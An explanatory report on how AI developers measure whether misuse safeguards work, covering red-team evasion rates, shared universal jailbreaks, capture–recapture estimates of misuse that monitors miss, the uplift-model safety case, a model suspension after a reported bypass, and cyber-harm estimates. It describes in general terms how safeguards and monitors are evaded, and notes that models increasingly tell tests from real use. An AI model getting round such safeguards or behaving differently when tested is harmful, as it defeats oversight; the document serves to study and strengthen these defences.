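The rule of three works only if the attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance that the next attempt fails. Attempts in a safeguard test are rarely independent. Suppose the 300 attempts came from ten testers who made 30 each, and that each tester kept to one general approach, which either works on the system or doesn't. The developer then has ten independent results, not 300, and the highest plausible rate is about 26 per cent.

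The problem is worse among real users because they can copy each other. Suppose two models each face 10,000 misuse attempts a year. On the first, each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, so around 100 succeed each year. On the second, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody discovers a universal bypass and posts it online before anyone makes an attempt. If that happens, all 10,000 attempts succeed; otherwise, none do. Both models average 100 successes a year. A test of 300 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing the first model's weakness through at least one success. It would almost certainly miss the second model's weakness, even if the yearly chance of a discovery were 50 per cent.

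Expert time has a similar weakness, because it measures only how long the first person needs to break a system, and later users may need almost no time. In the institute's comparison of two systems, the expert broke the weaker one in 10 minutes by finding and applying a vulnerability that was already public. The stronger one took seven hours because the expert had to develop a new attack. If that attack had leaked, the next attacker might have needed only minutes to break the stronger system too.

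The evasion rate from a shared bypass therefore depends heavily on how long the bypass keeps working. Suppose misuse attempts are spread evenly over the year, and a universal jailbreak circulates for two weeks before the developer fixes it. If everyone who tries in those two weeks succeeds, and nobody succeeds at any other time, the evasion rate for the year is 3.8 per cent. That single lapse would account for nearly all of the 4 per cent that Tern's developer allowed for. A fix within a day would reduce the rate to about 0.3 per cent. The calculation underestimates evasion in one respect, because patient misusers can wait for the next bypass.

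Developers have begun organising to respond to jailbreaks quickly. OpenAI planned a round-the-clock response team for Astra to investigate newly reported jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer in the paper by Clymer and colleagues updates its safeguards every 24 hours, pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets once the price falls to what a novice could afford. These measures help only with jailbreaks that the developer hears about. Someone who finds one and tells nobody can keep using it, although few people then have access to it.

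### Paid testers and real misusers

A rate measured on testers can overstate how much real misuse gets past safeguards. Testers are often far more skilled than the people they stand in for, and they face no risk of prison. They may also see information that no outsider could. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let its external testers read the monitor's reasoning and see in real time how the classifiers had labelled each request. An attacker without that feedback would have to work out from refusals alone which part of the system had blocked the request. The test requests also tend to be unusually hard to classify, because developers deliberately choose borderline cases.

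The developer wants some of this bias. Shah and colleagues argue that a real attacker may put in much more effort than the red team, so the team should get advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version of the system that is easier to attack. They also recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, since otherwise both may overlook the same thing. Nobody has established how much outside effort these advantages make up for, so a week of work with inside information might be equivalent to a month of work without it, or a year.

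The measured rate can also be too low. A red team has a few dozen people and a deadline, while a popular model has millions of users and stays available for months or years. The most skilled misusers may therefore be better at evasion than the testers, even if the average misuser is much worse. Testers also work from a list of requests prepared in advance, which may leave out misuse that looks like ordinary work.

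OpenAI uses many of the same red-teaming organisations for each launch because they already know its policies and systems. Their experience makes them better at finding familiar kinds of weakness, but it may also make their results more alike than newcomers' results would be, which again reduces the number of independent attempts.

A good red team probably overestimates the evasion rate for a novice working alone without access to other people's methods. But it seems more likely to underestimate the rate for the whole population of users over the life of a model, mainly because users share bypasses and some misuse looks ordinary. The deployment decision depends on the whole population, so developers should not treat their testers' skill as a safety margin in itself.

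### What developers learn after release

Developers can measure some things only once the public has the model: how quickly bypasses spread, how long they keep working, whether people return after a ban, and what misusers ask for. Developers publish some of this in threat reports, which describe misuse they found and stopped. OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had stopped an espionage campaign that used its Claude models against about 30 targets and succeeded against a few of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

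Reports like these are good evidence that misuse happens and of what it looks like. The Anthropic case also shows that misusers can get past safeguards for a while before anyone notices. But neither report gives an evasion rate, because calculating one requires the total number of attempts, and a developer can count only the attempts it has detected. The forty networks could be nearly all that existed or a small fraction of them.

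The counts can rise because a company gets better at detecting misuse, and they would fall to zero if it stopped looking. If a company closes 100 accounts one year and 200 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have become twice as good at finding it. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. That is presumably an improvement, but the blocked activity includes some by legitimate users, and the figure doesn't measure how much misuse still gets through.

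Checking a random sample of conversations does provide a denominator. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI randomly sampled past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and used an automated grader to look for violations. It forecast, for example, that 8.6 replies per 100,000 would break its rules on harassment. When OpenAI tested the same procedure on the previous model, the forecasts typically differed from that model's actual rates by a factor of about 1.2.

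Sampling works for harassment because harassment is fairly common. If one conversation in ten million were part of a weapons project, a developer would have to sample about 30 million to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The grader would then have to recognise it, and a grader that works like the monitor will tend to miss the same things. OpenAI also sampled only users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models, and people planning a crime may well opt out.

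Developers can partly measure how much misuse their monitors miss by continuing to attack their own system after release. If testers pose as ordinary customers and attempt misuse, the developer knows how many attempts they made and can count how many the monitors missed. This gives a detection rate for the live system, but only for the kinds of misuse the testers thought to imitate.

### Estimating the cases nobody saw

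Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the size of animal populations they cannot count directly. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If 30 per cent of the second batch are marked, the first catch was probably about 30 per cent of all the fish. Researchers have also used the method to estimate the size of hidden human populations, such as people who inject drugs.

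In principle it could work for misuse, with two detectors in place of the two catches. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an automated monitor flags 60 misusers and that tips from outside the company identify 40, of whom 12 are also among the monitor's 60. The monitor has caught 12 of the 40, or 30 per cent. If it catches the same share of everyone, its 60 cases are 30 per cent of the total:

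60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two detectors together have found 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different misusers, which leaves an estimated 112 undetected. This estimate is imprecise because the overlap is only 12. A standard calculation gives a range of roughly 120 to 265 for the total, so the number undetected could be from about 30 to nearly 180.

The method's assumption that the detectors are independent is a bigger worry than sampling error. Independence means that a misuser caught by one detector is no more or less likely to be caught by the other. In practice, both will tend to catch careless people. Suppose the 200 misusers are all careless and another 800 hide so well that neither detector ever finds them. The detectors would still flag 60 and 40 people, with 12 in common, so the estimate would still be 200 when the true number is 1,000.

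Dependence can also push the estimate up. If the monitor gets people banned before anyone outside has reason to complain about them, fewer names will appear on both lists. If the overlap is 4 instead of 12, the estimate becomes 600. The estimate also rises if the company fails to notice that flags on two accounts concern the same person.

A developer's own layers of monitoring are a poor choice for the two detectors. In GPT-5.6, a fast classifier scans every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a slower model. The slower model reviews only those conversations, so everything it flags is already on the classifier's list. The formula would then give a total equal to the number the classifier flagged, which implies no missed cases, however many there really were. Reports from police, other AI companies or victims would be more independent, though they mostly cover misuse that has already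 done some damage.

None of the test results above comes from capture–recapture, and it is unclear whether any developer has tried it on its own records of misuse. A company with an automated monitor and a steady supply of outside reports could easily do so. It should treat the result as a probable minimum, because careful misusers are likely to be missed by both. It would also need another way to estimate how many of the undetected misusers got help that mattered.

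## Turning safeguard tests into an estimate of risk

A red team may report that its members needed weeks to get a full set of answers out of a protected model. The developer still has to decide whether that is long enough. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needed more research. A month later, Clymer and colleagues proposed an "uplift model" that converts the time safeguards add to a misuser's work into expected harm, which the developer can compare with its harm level, T.

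The uplift model is part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues write one for an imaginary developer, who has to defend three claims. The first is that its AI assistant could push risk above T only by helping novices along one known route to harm. The second, which the uplift model supports, is that risk along this route stays below T while the safeguards work and the developer responds to problems. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as people use the assistant.

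### From delay to expected harm

A harmful project takes time, and many people who start one give up. An AI assistant shortens the project, so more of them finish. Safeguards lengthen it again, because people have to spend time getting past them. To estimate the risk, the developer needs to know how long the project takes in each case and how long people will keep at it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the estimate comes from |
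|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| f(t) | Distribution of the time t that misusers invest before they stop | Experts on the threat |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no AI assistant | Experts on the threat |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
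| Q | Harmful requests a misuser makes per day to an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| r | Number of requests the assistant has fulfilled | Runs from zero upwards |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests fulfilled | Red team |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with a protected assistant | Calculated from the rows above |

The developer estimates E(r) by combining the testers' evasion-cost curves, which plot requests fulfilled against time spent, and extending them past the point where testing stopped. Because testers differ, E(r) is a probability distribution over possible times.

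The central equation is

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A misuser needs r/Q days to make r requests without safeguards, and E(r) longer with them. Once that extra time has passed, the misuser has the same answers as someone with an unprotected assistant, and therefore the same chance of success. In this equation, safeguards only slow people down, which reduces risk because some people stop before they have finished.

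To get the yearly risk, the developer averages the chance of success over the different lengths of time that people persist, then multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage:

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The integrals run from time zero to infinity. The uplift is U = R_post − R_none, the harm that the protected assistant adds to the harm people would have done without it. The developer releases the assistant only if U is below T.

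This method calculates the share of people who get through, which the simpler formula N × e × p(c) × h took as an input. Experts don't need the calculation in clear cases. For example, if evading the safeguards generally takes more time than the assistant saves, they can already see that the assistant is of little use to a misuser.

### A worked example

Imagine a project that needs 100 answers from an AI assistant. At five requests a day it takes 20 days with an unprotected assistant, and it would take 90 days with no assistant at all. A hundred people start each year, and everyone who finishes has a one-in-5,000 chance of carrying out a mass-casualty attack. People persist for 30 days on average, following an exponential distribution, so the share still working after t days is exp(−t/30). (The example ignores the two-week minimum for an attempt, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

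With no safeguards, 51 per cent (exp(−20/30)) keep going long enough to finish. The developer then adds safeguards and engages a red team, which gets 25 requests fulfilled in 15 days. A straight-line extrapolation gives 60 days for 100 requests. The whole project would then take 80 days, and only 7 per cent would finish.

The straight line could easily be wrong. A tester who continued until day 20 might have found a universal jailbreak, after which each further answer would take almost no time. The safeguards would then add only 20 days, the project would take 40 days, and 26 per cent would finish, nearly four times the developer's estimate.

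| Situation | Length of project | Share who finish | Added risk of an attack per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 90 days | 5% | None |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 days | 51% | 1 in 110 |
| Safeguards add 20 days | 40 days | 26% | 1 in 230 |
| Safeguards add 60 days | 80 days | 7% | 1 in 2,500 |

The error in the added risk is much larger than the error in the share who finish. Five per cent would have finished without AI, so the developer expected the assistant to add two percentage points, but it actually adds 21. The added risk is about 11 times the estimate. If T is one in 1,000 a year, as it was for the imaginary model Tern, the developer believes the added risk is well below the limit when it is more than four times the limit.

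With the same figures, added risk reaches T when the safeguards add 49 days, so an estimate of 60 days leaves a margin of only 11. Nobody can rule out an error that large after extrapolating from a 15-day test to 60 days. Clymer and colleagues recommend extrapolating the curves cautiously if the developer tests only occasionally, but they think continuous testing is better.

Averaging the testers' times can also hide risk. If the safeguards add 20 days for half of all misusers and 100 days for the other half, the average delay is still 60 days. But 26 per cent of the first half and 2 per cent of the second finish, or 14 per cent overall. This is twice the share who would finish if everyone faced a 60-day delay, so the developer should use the full distribution of E(r) in the calculation.

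### Inputs that testing cannot supply

A red team can measure how long safeguards delay a project, but not how long a real misuser would persist, so Clymer and colleagues get f(t) by surveying experts. The shape of f(t) matters most when the safeguards are strong. Suppose two groups of misusers both persist for 30 days on average. The first follows the exponential distribution in the example. In the second, nine people in ten average 20 days and one in ten averages 120, with both subgroups also exponential. About 7 per cent of each group will last 80 days. If better safeguards stretch the project to 180 days, 0.25 per cent of the first group will finish and 2.2 per cent of the second, nine times as many. Strong safeguards remove the casual misusers, so the remaining risk comes from a committed few, whom the experts know least about.

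Researchers could at least measure part of the difference between p_none and p_pre. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety testing relies too heavily on fixed question sets, outside graders and red teams, and should instead measure uplift directly by studying people. Such studies would have to use safe stand-ins for the harmful task, and they wouldn't give f(t), because a paid volunteer has no reason to persist as long as someone who wants to hurt people.

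Other researchers use different units to measure the effort needed to evade safeguards. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures how long it takes to reach the first jailbreak within a fixed budget, using survival analysis, a method best known from medical trials. The analysis can include attempts that ran out of budget, because they still show that a jailbreak takes at least that long. However, the result covers only the first success, while the uplift model needs the time for all the requests in a project.

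Timm and colleagues estimate what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak, using the price of each attempt and how often attacks succeed. They also account for how varied the successful attacks are, because ten versions of one technique expose a model less than ten unrelated techniques do. They call safeguards weak if the estimate is below $500 and strong if it is above $5,000. The novices in the safety case may have almost $30,000 to spend, so some could afford to break safeguards rated strong. A developer should therefore compare the price of evasion with what misusers can pay before relying on the rating.

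### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing inputs that overstate the risk. This is easier for some assumptions than for others.

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the project. This leaves out quick successes, so it understates the risk unless the harm really does take that long. It becomes harder to defend as AI systems do more of the work themselves.
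2. A fixed number of attempts happen each year, spread evenly. This is conservative if the developer picks a high number, but the number has to include people who would not have tried without AI.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others. Expected harm stays the same without this assumption, as long as each person's chance of success is right. Shared jailbreaks do make bad years much worse than the average.
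4. The assistant affects risk only through the time a project takes. This understates the risk if the assistant also helps people to do more damage, so a cautious developer would raise D.
5. Misusers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant. Real misusers can look elsewhere for an answer that the safeguards block, or do without it. They would do so only if it helped them, so this assumption also tends to understate the risk.
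6. Misusers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing from more. Clymer and colleagues advise setting this number high.

Whether their advice on the sixth assumption is right depends on what else the developer holds fixed. If a project needs 100 answers in total, a higher daily number (Q) shortens it and raises the estimated risk, which is conservative. But the experts estimate p_pre as a function of time. If they have said that the project takes 20 days with an unprotected assistant, a higher Q means more answers over those 20 days and so more time spent on evasion, which lowers the estimated risk. At five requests a day and 0.6 days of evasion per request, the safeguards add 60 days. If misusers really need only two answers a day, the safeguards add 24 days, and 23 per cent of misusers finish instead of 7 per cent.

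The testing procedure makes up for some of this. Testers can take the requests in any order, starting with the easiest, while someone carrying out a real project usually has to follow a set order. Clymer and colleagues also want testers to know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice could learn, earn large bonuses for success and own no shares in the company. During testing, the developer makes fixes daily, but makes them early if a tester gets three answers, the most that the experts in the hypothetical case think a novice could use in a day. Without this rule, a tester with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole list before the first fix.

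The safety case requires the AI model to behave in tests as it does in real use. In support of this, Clymer and colleagues argued that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That evidence has weakened since 2025 because models have become better at telling tests from real use, so a developer making the same argument today would need new evidence.

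Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, but advise caution when the conclusion depends heavily on the details, as it does in the worked example. They also warn against making every input conservative, because evaluations that keep "crying wolf" would burden companies for no reason. Because the factors multiply, a developer who doubles a, D and the average chance of success overstates the risk by a factor of eight.

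The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), some of whose staff helped to write the paper, presents the method as one possible approach. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI expects developers to adapt it to other threats and, in some cases, to stricter thresholds. No developer appears to have published a release decision that relies on the uplift model, so nobody has compared its estimates with actual outcomes.

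### Response time as a margin

Because safeguards can weaken after release, Clymer and colleagues have the developer follow three policies. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T, keeps testing the safeguards after release, and corrects any problem within one month of seeing that risk is heading above T. The correction might be a better safeguard or, in an extreme case, restricted access. They chose one month arbitrarily, as a placeholder for the time a developer would need.

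To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. Misusers start projects at random times over a long period. At a chosen moment a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Misusers partway through a project keep their progress and continue at the faster, unprotected pace. The jailbreak attracts no new misusers. The average over many runs shows how quickly the yearly rate of harm climbs.

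In their example, risk crosses T three months after the safeguards fail. The developer has this margin because projects take time to complete even with an unprotected assistant. If the correction takes one month, the developer has two months to notice the problem. If a jailbreak stayed secret for longer than that, the developer would start the correction too late to finish it before risk crossed T.

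The three-month figure depends on the inputs Clymer and colleagues chose. The worked example above, where projects take 80 days with safeguards and 20 without, gives a different result. If the delay is spread evenly over the work, everyone already working on a project progresses four times as fast when safeguards fail. The rate at which people finish quadruples on the first day, which immediately puts the added risk above T. About five people finish in the first 20 days, compared with seven in a normal year. If the failure lasts a month, the year's total rises to about 12, above the ten that T allows. To stay within T, the developer could have at most one failure a year of about two weeks, including the time it takes to notice.

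Response time gives no margin when an attacker needs only a few answers, when the attack itself takes only days, or when people have downloaded the model's weights.

Even when the project is slow and the model runs on the developer's own servers, someone with a universal jailbreak could collect all 100 answers in an afternoon and work from them for the next 20 days. They would still have the answers if the developer shut down the model in the second week. The uplift model excludes this case by assuming that misusers gain nothing from extra requests in a day. That assumption is reasonable when each step of the project raises new questions, but not when a misuser can write down all the questions at the start.

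### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A company can withdraw a hosted model within hours. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and cut off every user that Friday. Amazon had called US officials on Thursday night to share a report on how to get past the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take the model down. A formal order arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the order and about a day after Amazon's call.

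The order was an export control that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

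The government acted because of Amazon's report, in which researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found they could do the same things. It also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. But a source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access.

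Deciding to withdraw the model seems to have been harder than withdrawing it. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Clymer and colleagues assume that a developer restricts access when its own estimate approaches T. But Anthropic thought the bypass was minor, the government thought it was a threat to national security, and neither seems to have published an estimate of expected harm that could have helped settle the question. A developer that counts on a one-month response should therefore allow time for a dispute about whether a response is needed.

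Repairing the safeguard took longer than shutting off access. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the suspension. That is within the one-month period. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. Its success rate applies only to a technique that Anthropic already knew about.

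The speed of the shutdown also depended on Amazon reporting the bypass. An attacker who found it would have kept quiet. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. This may help it find such cases, but only if something draws its attention to them. Finding a software flaw can also take far less time than the projects Clymer and colleagues have in mind, so even a three-day exposure could be too long for a serious bypass of this kind.

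Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor, partly on the grounds that its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. A jailbreak may unlock only those harmless requests. A red team drawing an evasion-cost curve should therefore count only answers that would help a misuser, or the curve will make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

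After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 regardless of the other factors. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum has since released the first version of a common framework for rating jailbreaks.

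How long a developer has to respond to a jailbreak depends partly on how much effort it takes and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that only a specialist could find and use spreads slowly and leaves the developer more time than one that anybody can copy from a website. Anthropic has said it will begin to deploy preliminary fixes for the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity. Developers could go further and use simulations of the harm in question to set a maximum correction time for each severity level, instead of allowing a month for all of them.

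## Deriving a capability threshold from expected harm

With the uplift model, a developer starts from one assistant and checks whether its safeguards keep risk below T. A regulator who wants one rule for all developers has to start from T and work back to the test result that should trigger stronger safeguards. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to do this for cyberattacks. They estimate that public access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that April, would add about $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. Safeguards would have to prevent about 98.5 per cent of this added harm to reduce it to $1 billion a year. However, most of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses, and the trigger they propose doesn't follow from the estimate.

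### From a test score to yearly harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the six-step method on which the calculation builds:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines a kind of attacker, a target and a type of attack. Existing lists give 560 combinations for cyberattacks, and the analysts keep a few that are plausible and representative.
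2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, mainly from past incidents.
4. Choose tests whose results can stand in for an AI system's ability. A useful test resembles the tasks in the scenario, has the confidence of other researchers, and is hard enough that the best systems still fail much of it.
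5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had a system with a given test result.
6. Combine the estimates. A computer draws a value for every factor from the experts' ranges, works out the harm, and repeats this many times to produce a range of totals.

In the fifth step, the experts estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI system would be to complete this part of the attack if a given task were the hardest the system could reliably solve. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The group then discusses the answers, and everyone revises their estimates. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

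The result is a curve of expected harm against test score, and the capability threshold is the score at which the curve reaches the harm level. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model adds $100 million of harm a year if it can solve only the first task, $300 million if it can solve the first two, $700 million if it can solve three, $1.5 billion if it can solve four and $4 billion if it can solve all five. With a harm level of $1 billion, the threshold lies between the third and fourth tasks. A cautious regulator might use the top of the experts' range instead of the average. If the top is three times as high, the threshold moves down to between the second and third tasks. If the regulator uses the average but safeguards cut exposure to a tenth, the threshold moves above the fifth task, because a model that solved all five would add only $400 million.

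The method has had only a limited trial. Murray and colleagues tested whether expert reviewers would notice mistakes by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. That is encouraging for estimates of attacks without AI, where experts have a long record to go on, but estimating the effect of AI is harder. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine human experts estimated this effect for only one of the nine scenarios. Language models simulating experts supplied the numbers at scale, and one person checked them for implausible values. The human experts disagreed more about numbers of attackers, attempts and damage than about probabilities, and their estimates spread further apart as the tasks got harder. A capability threshold will usually lie among the harder tasks, where these estimates are weakest.

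Tests also go out of date. One of the two tests the researchers used in December 2025 was no longer suitable by July 2026, because the best models were scoring about 93 per cent on it. When this happens, experts have to repeat the fifth step with a new test.

Murray and colleagues add that their method probably understates risk where a few rare attacks cause most of the harm, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average rather than the spread of outcomes around it. They recommend modelling such attacks separately.

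### The cyber estimate

Anterola and colleagues reduce the four factors to three. For each kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N, P and h are again attempts, chance of success and harm per success. Here P is the whole chance and not just the part AI adds, so they subtract the harm without AI (the terms with a zero) before adding up the kinds of attack:

ΔE[H] = Σ (N_AI × P_AI × h_AI − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

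They then adjust for the release condition, r, with a multiplier:

ΔE[H] under condition r = s_r × ΔE[H] under public access

The multiplier s_r is 1 for a public interface and lower for restricted access. It covers the evasion rate and everything else that affects how much of the model's ability reaches attackers.

The estimate of harm without AI comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which puts the present cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose about $200 billion of this and businesses another $200 billion, and the remaining $100 billion is spending on defence. The loss figures come from a survey of British businesses and one of about 10,000 American adults, which the researchers scaled up to the world by economic output.

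Each scaling step needs assumptions. For businesses, the researchers assume that all of a year's incidents together cost three times as much as the worst one. The American survey covered only six kinds of crime, so they divide its losses by these six crimes' share of all cybercrime against individuals. They list that share as 14 per cent in 2024 but use 30 per cent in the calculation. With 14 per cent, losses to individuals would be about $440 billion instead of $200 billion. Their interval is wide enough that the total would still fall within it.

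Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much Mythos Preview would add to each. The table combines the ten kinds into four groups.

| Kind of attack | Harm without AI, per year | Harm added by public access, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mass phishing and simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business email fraud and ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
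| Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| The most sophisticated attacks, including those on infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Ransomware against large firms shows how they get these numbers. They assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They then assume that AI adds 10 per cent more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60 per cent of these succeed:

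5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The 60 per cent comes from a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten runs. Anterola and colleagues say the range does not directly measure how often real crimes succeed, but they consider it the best public substitute. They also estimated the success rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, which gave 8.4 per cent. Using that figure for both kinds of attack on large firms would reduce the total only to about $52 billion, because most of the added harm comes from simpler crimes.

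### Why exposure has to fall to 1.5 per cent

To find how far safeguards must reduce exposure, Anterola and colleagues divide the harm they are willing to accept by the harm under public access:

$1 billion / $67.9 billion = 0.0147, or about 1.5 per cent

For a limit of $500 million, the answer is about 0.74 per cent.

This figure is a target for auditors to check safeguards against. It comes from dividing one amount of harm by another, so it doesn't measure how well any safeguard works. Murray and colleagues have analysts first work out how much mitigation a level of harm requires, then separately measure whether the mitigations in place achieve it. Nobody has yet done the second step for the cyber estimate.

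To do it, auditors would need to measure what goes into the multiplier, which Anterola and colleagues break down as

s = A × C × T × D + L

where A is the share of attackers who can get access, C is how much of the model's ability they can use, T is how much work they can get it to do, D is the share of misuse that goes undetected, and L is leakage, for example through insiders or stolen weights.

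Suppose a developer believes that its identity checks let through 20 per cent of attackers, that its safeguards leave the model's ability intact but halve the work each attacker can do, and that its detection misses 10 per cent of misuse. Multiplying these factors gives 1 per cent, and adding leakage of 0.5 per cent brings the multiplier to 1.5 per cent, almost exactly the target. If detection actually misses 20 per cent of misuse, the multiplier is 2.5 per cent and the added harm is $1.7 billion. If leakage is 2 per cent, even perfect detection leaves about $1.4 billion of added harm.

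Anterola and colleagues also chose multipliers for five release conditions, without measurements to support them. The next table shows the harm these multipliers imply, in billions of dollars a year, for the low, central and high estimates of current cybercrime.

| Release condition | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
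| Public interface | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public interface with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted users | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Internal use | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Expected harm from public access exceeds $1 billion in every column, even with filters. The exposure target falls from about 7.4 per cent at the lowest baseline to 0.74 per cent at the highest.

Expected harm under vetted access stays below $1 billion throughout, but only because the researchers assume vetting is very effective. Their multipliers run from 0.1 per cent for the least skilled attackers, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 9 per cent for state-backed attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. If the true values were a little over three times as high, expected harm would exceed $1 billion at the central estimate.

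The assumption that filters remove only about 42 per cent of the harm is much more pessimistic. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 did better in testing, missing 19.4 per cent of high-risk cyber examples. But if a filter missed the same share of whole attacks, public access would still add about $13 billion a year. Detection would have to be more than ten times better to meet the target on its own.

### How far the estimate depends on its assumptions

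Anterola and colleagues say that the inputs are their own illustrative estimates, which nobody should use for release decisions without independent checks. They did not survey experts or run the simulations that the six-step method requires, so the $67.9 billion is a single figure with no range. This problem is common, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little guidance on how to present such estimates without hiding their uncertainty behind a simplified score.

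They also chose the values for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion. Some of the results look implausible. For example, the table implies 1.2 successful attacks a year that cost $10 billion each, without any help from AI. Lukosiute and colleagues give $10 billion as a high estimate for WannaCry, the worldwide ransomware outbreak of 2017, and outbreaks on that scale do not happen every year. The added harm depends on the values for each kind of attack, which may be wrong even if the total is about right.

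The estimate may be too low. The formula subtracts all harm without AI from all harm with it, but the calculation counts only the extra attempts and leaves out existing criminals, who can also use a public model. If the 50,000 existing ransomware attempts against large firms also succeeded 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, that would add $20 billion to the $12 billion already counted. Including existing attempts for every kind of attack where the researchers expect AI to raise the success rate brings the total to about $164 billion and lowers the exposure target to 0.6 per cent.

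#### Defenders use AI as well

Anterola and colleagues count AI's benefit to defenders as zero in their central estimate. To test this assumption, they suppose that defensive AI cancels part of the added harm from the first two groups in the table, where they think defences are most mature. Cancelling 25, 50 and 75 per cent of that harm reduces the total to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion and $30.7 billion respectively. Cancelling all of it leaves about $18.25 billion, so they conclude that the harm from public access exceeds $1 billion even then.

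However, this test lets defenders cancel only harm that AI adds. Better software and faster repairs could also prevent some of the $500 billion in cybercrime that happens anyway. If defensive AI prevented about 14 per cent of it, the benefit would offset the whole $67.9 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues think AI's net effect on cybercrime could turn out to be beneficial, though they say that confirming this would take more data. The conclusion about public access is therefore less secure than the test suggests. (Some of the benefit wouldn't depend on public access, because a developer can give defenders the model first.)

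#### A yearly total and a single disaster

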